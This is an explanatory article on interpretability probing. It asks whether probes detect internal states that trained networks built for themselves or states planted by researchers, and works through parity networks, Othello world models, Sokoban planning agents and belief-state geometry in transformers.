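# Can a probe read a state that a trained model built for itself?

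## What it means for a state to be self-built, read or planted

A probe is a small statistical model that researchers fit to the numbers inside a larger, already trained neural network to find out what information those numbers carry. Probing is part of interpretability, the attempt to work out what networks learn and why they behave as they do. Researchers have to work this out because people specify how models learn but not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field.

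Training can therefore leave a network with internal states that nobody planned, such as a record of the position in a board game or a running estimate of what comes next. Such a state is self-built. A probe's output about a state is a reading. A reading can also be correct because of something a person put into the network, the probe, or the label on the result. Whatever the person put there is planted. Most disputes about probing are about which of these things happened.

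### Networks and activations

A neural network turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers in stages called layers. A typical layer takes weighted sums of its inputs, then applies a nonlinear function to the results, such as ReLU, which replaces every negative value with zero. Without the nonlinear functions, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer computes for one position of the input, and each number in the list belongs to one unit, or neuron.

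Training sets a network's weights by repeatedly running it on examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the targets, and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Ordinarily, the targets specify only the output and not the activations in between, and many different sets of activations would produce the same output.

Two designs come up often. A recurrent network takes its input one item at a time, and its activation at step t depends on the new item and on its activation at step t − 1. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes the positions of a text in parallel. Each position has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer updates by adding its output.

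### How researchers fit and test a probe

To build a probe, a researcher picks a property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, and labels a set of inputs with it. The network processes each input, and the researcher saves the activation h from one layer. A linear probe then predicts the label from a weighted sum:

ŷ = g(W·h + b)

Here W and b are the probe's weights, and g turns the sum into a prediction (for a yes-or-no property, a probability). An optimiser adjusts W and b to match the predictions to the labels as closely as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. If this works, W gives a direction in activation space along which the property varies.

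A probe should be scored on inputs that were not used to fit it. Activations are long lists of numbers, and a linear probe with a thousand weights can usually fit any labels on five hundred examples, even random ones. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) also want the test data to be of a different kind from the fitting data, since a probe may pick up an accidental correlate of the property that holds throughout one dataset.

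Good accuracy on held-out data shows that the property is decodable from that layer. Barez and colleagues stress that this doesn't show whether later layers use the information. A poor score is ambiguous too, because the information may be missing or the probe may be too weak to extract it.

### A worked example: odd or even

Suppose a network receives a string of zeros and ones, one bit at a time, and must track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. This is the running parity of the string. For 1, 0, 1, 1, the running parity is odd, odd, even, odd.

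No weighted sum of the raw bits can give this answer, as the two-bit case shows. Suppose w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c were positive whenever the count is odd and negative whenever it is even. The string 0, 0 requires c < 0. The strings 1, 0 and 0, 1 require w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0, and adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. Since c is negative, w₁ + w₂ + c is larger than w₁ + w₂ + 2c, so it is also positive. But the string 1, 1 has an even count, so the same sum must be negative, which is a contradiction. The same proof applies to longer strings when all but two of the bits are zero.

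The bends in a network's activation functions matter. For example, suppose a recurrent network with two units, p and q, computes p = ReLU(s + x) and q = ReLU(s + x − 1), where x is the new bit and s is the value of p − 2q at the previous step, starting from zero.

| Step | Bit | Ones so far | Running answer | p | q | p − 2q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | odd | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | odd | 1 | 0 | 1 |
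| 3 | 1 | 2 | even | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | odd | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is a weighted sum of two activations, with weights 1 and −2. It equals 1 exactly when the count is odd. Training a linear probe on p and q would easily produce those weights or others that work as well.

A person chose that network. To see whether training produces anything similar, van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks on short bit strings. In one case, they trained a layer of 100 units on every string of up to ten bits. Some of their networks gave the right answer for strings of up to 10,000 bits, the longest they tried.

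To find out how, they treated each distinct activation as a state and recorded which state followed it on a 0 and which on a 1. This gives a diagram of the network as a simple machine, called an automaton. Early in training, the diagram grew into a tree with a separate branch for every training string, in effect a lookup table. Around the time the training error reached zero, branches began to merge. In all 103,460 pairs that merged, the two strings call for the same answers whenever the same digits are added to both. The merged diagram was equivalent to a two-state machine that switches states on a 1 and stays in the same state on a 0.

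Van Rossem and Saxe did not fit a linear probe. A single direction may separate the odd activations from the even ones in a network like theirs, but this is not guaranteed. A researcher could find out by fitting a probe.

### Three places where a person can plant the answer

The most visible place to plant a state is the system itself. Whoever wrote the two-unit network chose p and q to hold the answer, so a probe that finds the answer there has found what that person put in. A milder approach is to train the network as usual but add a target that trains one inner unit to match the running answer. Concept bottleneck models, which Sharkey and colleagues discuss, build human concepts into training in roughly this way. An experimenter can also leave training alone and overwrite the state during a run, for example by setting p and q to 1 and 0 after the string 1, 1, which makes an even count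 look odd. All of these methods are legitimate, and researchers use hand-written networks because they know what a tool should find there. But it is a mistake to count finding a planted state as a discovery about training.

Planting is harder to spot when it happens in the probe. Suppose a layer only copies the first two bits. It does not compute their parity, and by the two-bit proof a linear probe for parity must fail on it. A probe with one ReLU unit can compute x₁ + x₂ − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and score perfectly on the same layer. Barez and colleagues describe this as the difference between a property that is encoded in an activation and one that is only computable from it.

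In *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, Goedecke illustrates the point with a mind-reader fluent in German who observes the brain of someone who is not. By piecing together that person's reactions to various letter combinations, the mind-reader could find a pattern that occurs whenever a German verb is on the page, even though the person cannot tell a verb from a noun. In a more extreme example, a row of zeros "encodes" the prime numbers for anyone who picks out the right positions. The knowledge is in the decoding rule, and this is the main reason for keeping probes simple and for using control tasks, which measure how much a probe can learn by itself from arbitrary labels.

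A reading can also go wrong when the network and the probe both work properly, because a person chose the label. Probing needs labels in advance, so, as Sharkey and colleagues observe, it can only find concepts that researchers were already looking for. Suppose a researcher labels strings by whether they have an odd or even number of 1s, but happens to use only strings with at most one 1. On those strings, "odd" and "contains a 1" are the same label. The probe would score perfectly on a network that records only whether a 1 has appeared, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the network tracks parity. The string 1, 0, 1, 1 exposes the error at the third bit, where the number of 1s becomes even but the network's record does not change.

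Even a correct label can lead us to claim too much about a network. The network that van Rossem and Saxe examined ended up with far more than two states, which they reduced to two with a standard algorithm that merges redundant states. The resulting two-state machine correctly describes what the network computes, but this doesn't establish that the network uses "odd" and "even" as units in its computation. A probe with two labels can't show whether it does, because the probe would return two groups either way.

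### Why "self-built" comes in degrees

Nobody trains a network without choosing a task, some data and an architecture, so no state is free of human influence. For running parity, one can line up the arrangements by how much of the answer a person specified:

- A person writes the weights, as with p and q.
- Training includes a target for an inner unit.
- Training scores the output at every position of the string. *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) describes a network with this kind of training, on strings of 64 values.
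- Training scores only the answer for the whole string, as in earlier work by Graves. The running answers along the way are then one possible route to the end, and no target mentions them.
- Training never mentions parity at all. Imagine a network that learns to predict the next bit of a stream in which every ninth bit is a check digit, there to make the count of ones in its group even. Keeping track of parity would help with every ninth prediction.

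The last case is the closest to how language models come about, and even there somebody sent the check digits.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn part of this ordering into tests. They fix in advance a class of simple functions, typically linear ones, and consider a state that one of these functions can read from the network's activations. They call the state *learned* if no comparably simple function can read it directly from the input. They call it *emergent* if no simple function can read it from the output, in which case the task did not force the network to form it. (*Emergent* here does not mean that the state appeared suddenly.) They add a condition on whether the output depends on the state, which researchers check with interventions that deliberately change the activations.

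The two-bit proof shows that the networks of van Rossem and Saxe learn parity. Parity is not emergent there, because it is the network's output, so a probe that read "odd" from the activations would tell us little new. The merging of states is more interesting, because no training target required it. Li and colleagues cite an older case that is a better example of an emergent state. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and found one unit that tracked whether the review was favourable, even though the next character reveals little about that.

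The "learned" test rules out more than one might expect. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain, in roughly linear form, facts about gender and about countries and their capitals. A linear probe that finds geography in a language model may therefore be detecting information that was already in the text, and Li and colleagues hold that ruling this out would take more work.

Calling a state "self-built" makes sense only as a comparison that holds fixed the task and its targets, the data, the architecture, the size of the starting weights, the label, and the kind of probe allowed. The claim is that training produced the state, so the probe should succeed on the trained network and do clearly worse on both the raw input and an untrained copy. The untrained copy serves as a null model, a system that researchers know to lack the structure.

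When van Rossem and Saxe trained networks on parity with enough data and small starting weights, the networks' states merged and accuracy on 100-bit strings rose to 100%. With less data or larger starting weights, the networks still fitted their training strings, but they remained lookup tables and did no better than chance at 100 bits. A probe tested only on the short training strings could read "odd" correctly from both kinds of network. Architecture also matters. In a small transformer that learned subtraction on a number circle, they saw merging in the attention pattern (the weights that govern how positions draw on one another) but no clear merging in the hidden activations. The claim that networks trained on parity build a parity state is therefore too loose to be true or false unless it specifies the data, starting weights and architecture.

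### Having a state and representing it

A parity state is about the string, and a system can have one without representing its own state. The two-unit network, for example, has a parity state and uses it for every answer, but nothing in it is about p and q. To have a second-order representation, the network would need another part that carries information about those units themselves, such as that they currently stand at "odd" or that something has disturbed them.

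*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) compares introspection with reflection in programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory. A reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Every network uses its activations, and the dispute is over whether any network also obtains descriptions of its activations and acts on those descriptions.

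They set two conditions for a convincing test. The first is privileged access, meaning that the report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone would not allow. In the parity task, anyone who sees the string can count the ones, so a network that correctly reports "my parity unit stands at odd" has not shown that it has access to its own state. To test for access, the state must first be made to differ from what the string implies, as happens when an experimenter overwrites p and q.

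The second condition is that the report comes from a second-order representation. A report can meet the first condition without meeting this one. In normal running p never exceeds 2, so we could add a third unit that fires whenever p is above 2 and connect it to the sentence "my state has been altered". If an experimenter then sets p to 5, the sentence appears. It is true, and no one could have predicted it from the input string. But the unit only checks whether p exceeds a threshold, so it would miss a change from (0, 0) to (1, 0), even though that change flips the answer. Singh and colleagues use a similar rule, which fires when an activation grows too large, to argue that accurate reports cannot establish introspection without evidence about the mechanism. They remark that sentiment analysis also reads off hidden states and nobody calls it introspection, since a state can vary with another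 state without being about it.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) calls the two mechanisms first-order leakage and second-order access. In the first, a disturbance simply propagates to the report. In the second, one part of the computation reads or summarises the state of another. The paper adds an awkward case in between, where the disturbance changes how the model encodes the question, so the model answers a slightly different one.

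A probe can read a parity state that a network built for itself even if the network has no second-order representations, meaning representations of its own states. A network might also have a second-order representation of a state that an experimenter planted a moment earlier.

### The main views

Some of the disagreement about probes is really about what it takes for an internal state to be real. Goedecke borrows a scale from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1991 paper *Real Patterns*, which concerns human beliefs. At one end beliefs are physical items in the brain. Further along they are patterns that earn the name by predicting behaviour, then a matter of how observers choose to describe one another, and at the far end there are none. One could take any of these lines about a parity state. The working positions on probing are narrower, and plenty of researchers hold several of them together:

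- Probes find what training built, and the evidence is a simple probe that does well on new data and much worse on the raw input or an untrained network.
- A reading carries weight when a theory of the task predicted the structure before anyone looked for it.
- A successful reading may reflect the probe's own capacity to compute the answer.
- The structure may be real and still owe nothing to learning, because the architecture, the data or chance would have produced it anyway.
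- A state counts only if the system uses it, so that changing the state changes behaviour in the predicted way.
- Nobody should trust an instrument on unknown states until it has found known ones, which experimenters can plant for the purpose, for instance by concept injection (adding the activation pattern for a known concept to a running model).
- A model's reports about itself show self-representation only if they depend on a second-order representation of states that nobody planted.
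- A reading is worth having only if it tells researchers more than a baseline observer could work out from the prompt or transcript.

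## The case that probes find what training built

On the discovery view, training may produce a network that tracks a hidden variable, even though nobody labelled the variable or put it in a target. Suppose the network is trained only to predict the next item in a sequence, or only to win a game, and the variable determines which predictions or moves are good. Tracking it is then a compact way to do well. If the network learns to do so, a probe fitted afterwards can read the variable.

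*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the argument with a network that plays the board game Othello. The network receives only lists of moves, and the position changes a great deal from turn to turn, yet its moves are nearly always legal, so it must be tracking the board. The rival explanation is "surface statistics", a long list of memorised correlations between moves that happens to yield legal continuations. Legal play alone isn't enough to rule this out, since the parity networks that stayed lookup tables also answered every training string correctly, so the case rests on what researchers found inside the Othello network.

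### A board that nobody showed the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the mover's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so whether a move is legal may depend on one made thirty moves earlier.

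In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of Othello moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was an arbitrary symbol to the network, and nothing in the input showed which squares were neighbours. The network was trained only to predict the next move, using 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained copy. They then trained another copy on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was only 0.02%, so the network can't have been looking up whole games.

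They then fitted probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. At its best layer, a linear probe was wrong 20.4% of the time on the trained network and 26.7% of the time on a network with random weights, so on that evidence training had added very little. A probe with a hidden layer of ReLU units had an error of 1.7% on the trained network and 25.4% on the random one. The random network is a null model that passes on a scrambled copy of the moves. The same kind of probe with the same labels could not recover the board from that copy, so most of what let the probe read the board in the trained network must have come from training.

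Li and colleagues next changed the board that the probe read. In a position where E6 held a white disc, for example, they adjusted the activations for the latest move until the probe read E6 as black, then let the network finish its computation. If later layers use this board, the predicted moves should be legal on the edited board, even if they are illegal on the real one. To score this, they took as many top predictions as the edited board has legal moves, and counted both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The predictions averaged 2.68 such errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it.

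A second set of 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach, and the errors on those boards fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is the hardest to explain with surface statistics, because no game in the training data leads to such a board.

The edits also suggest that the network keeps recomputing the board from layer to layer, so there is no single place where one can overwrite it. When the researchers changed a disc's colour at one layer, the next layer could partly restore the original, using information from the unedited moves. They got the best results by repeating the edit over five layers.

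### Black and white were the wrong labels

Because linear probes had done so badly, Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels and found a linear representation in the same trained network. Their probe classified each disc as the current player's ("mine") or the opponent's ("yours"). The table gives each probe's accuracy at its best layer. The first two rows come from the 2022 experiments and the last from 2023.

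| Probe | Labels | Random network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 73.3% | 79.6% |
| One hidden layer | black, white, empty | 74.6% | 98.3% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 37% | 99.6% |

The 37% is oddly low, since always answering "empty" would score about 53%. The new probe also scores well above the 73.3% in the first row, which is a more demanding comparison.

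The parity proof from the first section explains why the labels mattered so much. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. So "black" depends on whether two yes-or-no facts agree, and no weighted sum of the two can express that. A linear probe for colour can find the empty squares but does no better than chance on the colour of the discs. With 53% of squares empty, its accuracy would be 53 + 47/2 = 76.5%, close to the 79.6% in the table and the 75% that Nanda and colleagues give for the same kind of probe.

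The probe with a hidden layer could get past this, because its ReLU units can combine ownership with whose turn it is. So in the 2022 reading, the network had already represented the board, and the probe probably translated that representation into colours. If the researchers had fitted a linear colour probe only to positions with black to move, it should have worked, since "black" and "mine" mean the same thing in those positions.

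Ownership is the more natural label for this task because, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's. A network that records ownership can use one set of rules for both players. The same paper reports that a linear probe works even on a single-layer Othello network.

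This episode is good evidence that the board representation did not come from the experimenters' labels. They expected the network to represent pieces as black or white, but it was organised differently. Nanda and colleagues also found evidence that doesn't depend on a probe's accuracy. Some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that draw information from earlier positions, attended only to every other move, picking out one player's moves.

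It also shows that a failed linear probe is weak evidence that a network lacks a linear representation. The 2022 result was correct for the labels that the researchers chose, but the conclusion about the network was wrong. A person had to think of a better label, and Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They imagine a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. Newton's law of gravitation uses the squared distance, so the neuron may directly record a quantity the network uses, even though it looks like a nonlinear record of distance. One remedy is to derive the expected structure from a theory of the task before probing, as work on belief-state geometry does.

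With the right labels, editing became simpler. Nanda and colleagues replaced the repeated adjustments with a single addition at each layer:

x′ = x + αd

Here x is the activation, d is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets how far x moves along d. Changing a disc's owner this way cut the errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as the 2022 method. Erasing a disc cut them from 2.73 to 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the 2022 method.

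They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. This surprised them because a program that updates its board one move at a time would need this information, but a transformer doesn't work through the moves that way. Subtracting the direction for one flipped disc reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network appears to use it, though less cleanly than it uses the board itself.

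### A state that belongs to the agent

Anyone with the move list and the rules can reconstruct an Othello board, but they can't reconstruct an agent's plan this way, because two agents in the same position may intend to do different things. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto targets in an 8×8 grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable.

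The agent was a recurrent network trained by trial and error for 250 million steps. It was "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no explicit model of how the game responds to moves and no planning procedure. It held 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers, and updated them three times before every move.

The researchers guessed that a planner might record two things for each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Either label could also be "never". The labels are available only after the episode ends, because they describe what the agent went on to do. A linear probe for one square has 32 inputs and 5 possible answers, so it has only 160 weights.

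The same kind of probe did far worse when fitted to the agent's raw observation of the board than when fitted to its activations. Adding the surrounding 3×3 patch to the probe's input helped a lot with the observation but barely helped with the activations, which suggests that the agent had already gathered the relevant information at each square.

A weakness of this baseline is that an observation-only probe receives only one square, or nine, so it has no information about a wall on the far side of the grid. The agent's activations for the square being probed may include that information, because the agent's layers pass information between neighbouring squares. Part of the gap could therefore exist because the activations contain information about more of the grid, even if they don't encode a plan.

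Other results make it more likely that the probes are reading a plan. When the researchers forced the agent to stand still for five moves, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over the 15 extra updates. The readings often formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the grid. In some levels the agent seemed to extend routes from both ends, or to drop a route that wouldn't work, but these are selected examples that the researchers interpreted by eye.

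The interventions were a more direct test. The researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the agent's activations at squares on the short route, and its vector for a direction of travel at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The control was random vectors of similar size.

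| What the edit redirected | Layer | Probe directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| The agent's path | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| The agent's path | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's path | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| A box's path | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| A box's path | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely from one set to the next, so including them mattered. The probe directions still did better in every row. The agent also began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the point in training when the probes could read its plans. Together, these results are decent evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them.

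A later study, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026), offers a partial check. It gave a group of AI agents the same trained network and asked whether the network plans, but withheld the findings and web access. On average, the group recovered 8.33 of the 11 findings that Du and Chung had listed from the original paper. It did better on probing than on interventions, and did not discover that the network searches from both ends. This is weaker evidence than an independent replication, because Chung worked on both papers and the original may have been in the AI models' training data. Other AI systems did much worse on the same task, apparently because they chose unsuitable things to probe for early on, so success here also depended heavily on the choice of label.

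Networks can also learn goals from other agents' behaviour. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the actions of agents that visited coloured locations in a set order. The data contained no rewards or subgoal labels. In a grid world, a linear probe could still read the current subgoal, and its confidence rose as the agent's behaviour gave more evidence. The researchers then trained a small add-on for each subgoal. Switching these on in sequence got the network to complete longer tasks in new orders. The add-ons worked best near the middle of the network, while the probe read subgoals well all the way to the last layer. Because the add-ons were themselves trained on labelled subgoals, their success is less direct evidence than success from adding a probe's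 direction would be.

### What counts as a world model

People often describe results like these by saying that a network has a "world model". Researchers were using the term in different senses, so Li and colleagues defined it in 2025. Their definition has the following parts.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the Othello experiments |
|---|---|---|
| W | the world | the game being played |
| α | how the world produces data | writing down the moves |
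| X | the input | the list of moves |
| f₁ | the first part of the network | the layers before the probe |
| Z | the activations | what the probe receives |
| f₂ | the rest of the network | the layers after the probe |
| M | a simplified world | the contents of the 64 squares |
| φ₁ | the map from W to M | looking at the board |
| g | the map from Z to M | the probe |

The activations contain a world model if, for each state w of the world,

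φ₁(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

In other words, looking at the board gives the same answer as writing down the moves, running the first part of the network and applying the probe. In practice, the two answers only need to agree closely.

A complicated enough g could compute the board by itself, so g and φ₁ must both be simple. The "learned" test from the first section then excludes models that were already in the input. For many physical systems, for example, a long enough run of single measurements already contains a smoothly distorted copy of the system's full state, so finding such a copy inside a network that predicts the next measurement would not be impressive.

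In Othello, the "learned" test gives different results for whether a square is empty and for who owns each disc. A square is occupied if its symbol appears in the move list, which a weighted sum can detect, so reading whether a square is empty doesn't count as learned. Ownership is harder because it depends on flips, and it is what makes the result interesting. The board also seems to pass the "emergent" test, since different boards can have the same legal moves, so the output doesn't simply contain the board.

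The definition treats causation separately. A world model is causally complete if it determines the network's whole output. Li and colleagues think this is realistic only for synthetic tasks. A weaker version requires only that it determine some aspect of the output, such as which moves are legal. The Othello edits support the weaker version.

This definition of a world model is about how a network works, so perfect performance isn't enough to meet it. A lookup table could play noughts and crosses perfectly without a model of the game. The definition also covers only the current state of the world, so a network can meet it without representing the rules of the game or what an action would do.

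### One board or many local rules?

Some researchers accept that a probe can read the board but doubt that the network relies on a single board. The network may instead hold many small rules, each good enough in some positions. A probe that sorts the activations into 64 squares would then make these rules look more orderly than they are.

Some of the evidence for this comes from Nanda and colleagues themselves. If the network worked out the board before the legal moves, the board should be readable at an earlier layer. From about move 30 onwards, the legal moves were sometimes readable first, and more often as the game went on. This was true even when the researchers required only 90% of the board to be correct. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough to find them. But editing the network's representation of the board in these positions still cut errors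 from 1.99 to 0.11, so any shortcuts seem to operate alongside that representation.

Finding rules inside the network doesn't settle the matter either. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes 2024 work by Lin and colleagues, who called the network "a bag of heuristics". Yet one neuron in that work responds to a trapping move by updating the network's record of the trapped discs. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) also looks for rules in individual neurons, but it describes a network that updates its board and then uses the board to predict legal moves. An ordinary Othello program also has many rules that all read and write the same board, so rules count against a unified board only if they bypass it.

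A better test is whether the network treats a board the same way regardless of the moves that led to it. According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa and colleagues found in 2024 that a network trained on championship games failed this test. It would predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The network trained on random games did not have these problems.

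That difference fits the discovery view fairly well. In the 2022 experiments, one network was trained on about 140,000 championship games and the other on 20 million random ones. The best probe misread 9.4% of squares in the championship network and 1.7% in the other, so the board was harder to read in the network that handled boards inconsistently. Still, a score of around 90% could easily have been taken as success, and a probe alone would not have revealed the inconsistency.

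Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned very similar board features. They consider this much stronger evidence that such models learn to represent the board than the earlier work provided. The similarity makes the board features less likely to be a quirk of one network, but all seven models could still have learned the same shortcuts.

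*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) presents a harder problem for the discovery view. It tests what a trained network carries over to a new task by giving the network a small amount of new data and seeing how it extrapolates. Networks trained on orbits did not extrapolate according to Newtonian mechanics, and Othello networks extrapolated as though the legal next moves mattered more than where the discs were. The board edits don't resolve this problem, because they test how a network uses its board on the task it was trained for. A network could use its board for that task and still not draw on it when learning a new one.

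Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, takes a middle position called the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. Networks often do capture real regularities, but their competence is spread over fragments that are reliable only locally, and their internal variables tend not to match the natural variables of the subject. Othello is a reason for caution about this mismatch, since the network's variables looked like a poor match only until researchers tried labelling the pieces "mine" and "yours". Li and colleagues largely agree about the fragments, accepting that a network may combine a world model with brittle shortcuts, in which case the world model explains only part of the network's behaviour.

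More recently, Cao and colleagues studied whether the network also represents the rules. They found that linear probes can separate legal moves from illegal ones, and can distinguish between playing on an occupied square, failing to trap a disc and moving out of turn. They also tried a method that needs no labels, based on how far the activations shift from one move to the next. Given one illegal move and one legal move, it ranked the illegal one as more suspicious about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The network follows the rules less well as the game goes on, and by move 58 it gives illegal moves a combined probability of 7.1%. Cao and colleagues leave open whether pushing the activations towards one kind of violation would make the network commit it.

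## The case for predicting the structure before looking for it

Researchers arrived at the labels "mine" and "yours" for Othello only after "black" and "white" had failed. Anyone who tries enough labels on enough layers will eventually find one that a probe can read. If a theory fixes the label and predicts the shape of the activations before anyone examines the network, the experimenter can't adjust the label to suit the result. An unusual shape makes a better test, because few networks would match it by luck.

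The most developed theory of this kind is computational mechanics, which began as a way to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. It describes what an observer must track to predict a process as well as possible. The proposal is that a network trained to predict the process will learn to represent the same information.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

A hidden Markov process has states that an observer can't see. At each step it emits a symbol and either moves to another state or stays where it is, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. The observer sees the symbols and has to infer from them how likely each hidden state is. These probabilities make up the belief state.

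Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used a process known as Mess3, which has three states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's own letter (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 0.85, or one of the other letters with probability 0.075 each. So the chance of staying in state 1 and emitting A is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. Working out every combination gives one matrix per letter. These are the matrices for A and B:

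| From | A, to 1 | A, to 2 | A, to 3 | B, to 1 | B, to 2 | B, to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 |
| State 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 | 0.765 | 0.00375 |
| State 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 |

Write the belief as a row of three probabilities, η, and the matrix for letter x as T(x). When the observer sees x, the new belief is

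η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

This is Bayes' rule. The sum in the denominator is the probability the observer gave to x beforehand, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Before any letters arrive, the three states are equally likely, so η = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Suppose the first letter is A. The entry for state 1 is (0.765 + 0.0425 + 0.0425)/3 = 0.2833, and the entries for states 2 and 3 are 0.025 each. The three entries sum to 0.3333, and dividing each by that sum gives a belief of (0.85, 0.075, 0.075).

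Now suppose the second letter is B.

- State 1: 0.85 × 0.0675 + 0.075 × 0.00375 + 0.075 × 0.00375 = 0.0579
- State 2: 0.85 × 0.0425 + 0.075 × 0.765 + 0.075 × 0.0425 = 0.0967
- State 3: 0.85 × 0.00375 + 0.075 × 0.00375 + 0.075 × 0.0675 = 0.0085

The sum is 0.1632, so the new belief is (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). If the letters had come in the order B, A, the first two numbers would have been swapped, so counting letters isn't enough to get the belief right.

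Since the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one state. After seeing an A, even an observer who had been certain of state 2 would give state 1 a probability of 0.0425/0.11375, or 0.37. After any letter, at least one state has a probability of 0.37 or more, so no belief can fall in the middle of the triangle, where all three are lower. This leaves a hole there. Each of the three possible next letters maps the whole triangle, including the hole, to a smaller, distorted copy near one corner, and the letter after that makes copies of the copies. Plotting the beliefs for all possible strings therefore gives a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

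### Finding the fractal in a transformer

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next letter of Mess3 strings. It had four layers, 64 numbers in each activation and a context of ten letters. Its training data contained only letters, with no states, matrices or beliefs. They then calculated the correct belief for every possible input and fitted a linear regression from the final layer's activation a to the belief b:

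b ≈ Wa + c

This is a linear probe that outputs three numbers instead of a label. The fitted W picks out a plane in the 64-dimensional space, and on that plane the activations formed the predicted fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The fractal emerged gradually over training, and the regression error fell as the transformer's predictions improved.

Mess3 has a weakness as a test, though, because simple arithmetic is enough to recover the belief from the next-letter probabilities. The probability that the next letter is A is 0.114 + 0.659 × (the probability of state 1), and the same formula holds for the other two letters and states. The transformer was trained to produce those probabilities, so a network with nothing but good next-letter predictions would show the same fractal. By Li and colleagues' definition, the belief in Mess3 is learned but not emergent.

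A second process avoids this problem. It emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. Suppose an observer knows that the first bit of a group has just appeared. The next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, so a network that represented only next-bit predictions would not distinguish a first bit of 0 from a first bit of 1. An ideal observer must hold different beliefs in the two cases, because it needs the first bit to predict the third.

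This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-bit prediction. Shai and colleagues used the regression to assign each belief state a position, then measured the distances between pairs of positions. These distances closely matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but poorly matched those between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). So the transformer represented differences that had no effect on its next output.

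The researchers first looked for the beliefs in the final layer and didn't find them. No other single layer contained them either. The regression recovered them only when it received the activations of all the layers together. The theory allows for this, since the final layer only has to represent whatever determines the next bit. But the theory doesn't specify which layers should hold the beliefs, so the researchers had to choose which layers to use after seeing the first result.

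### How much of the shape the experimenter supplied

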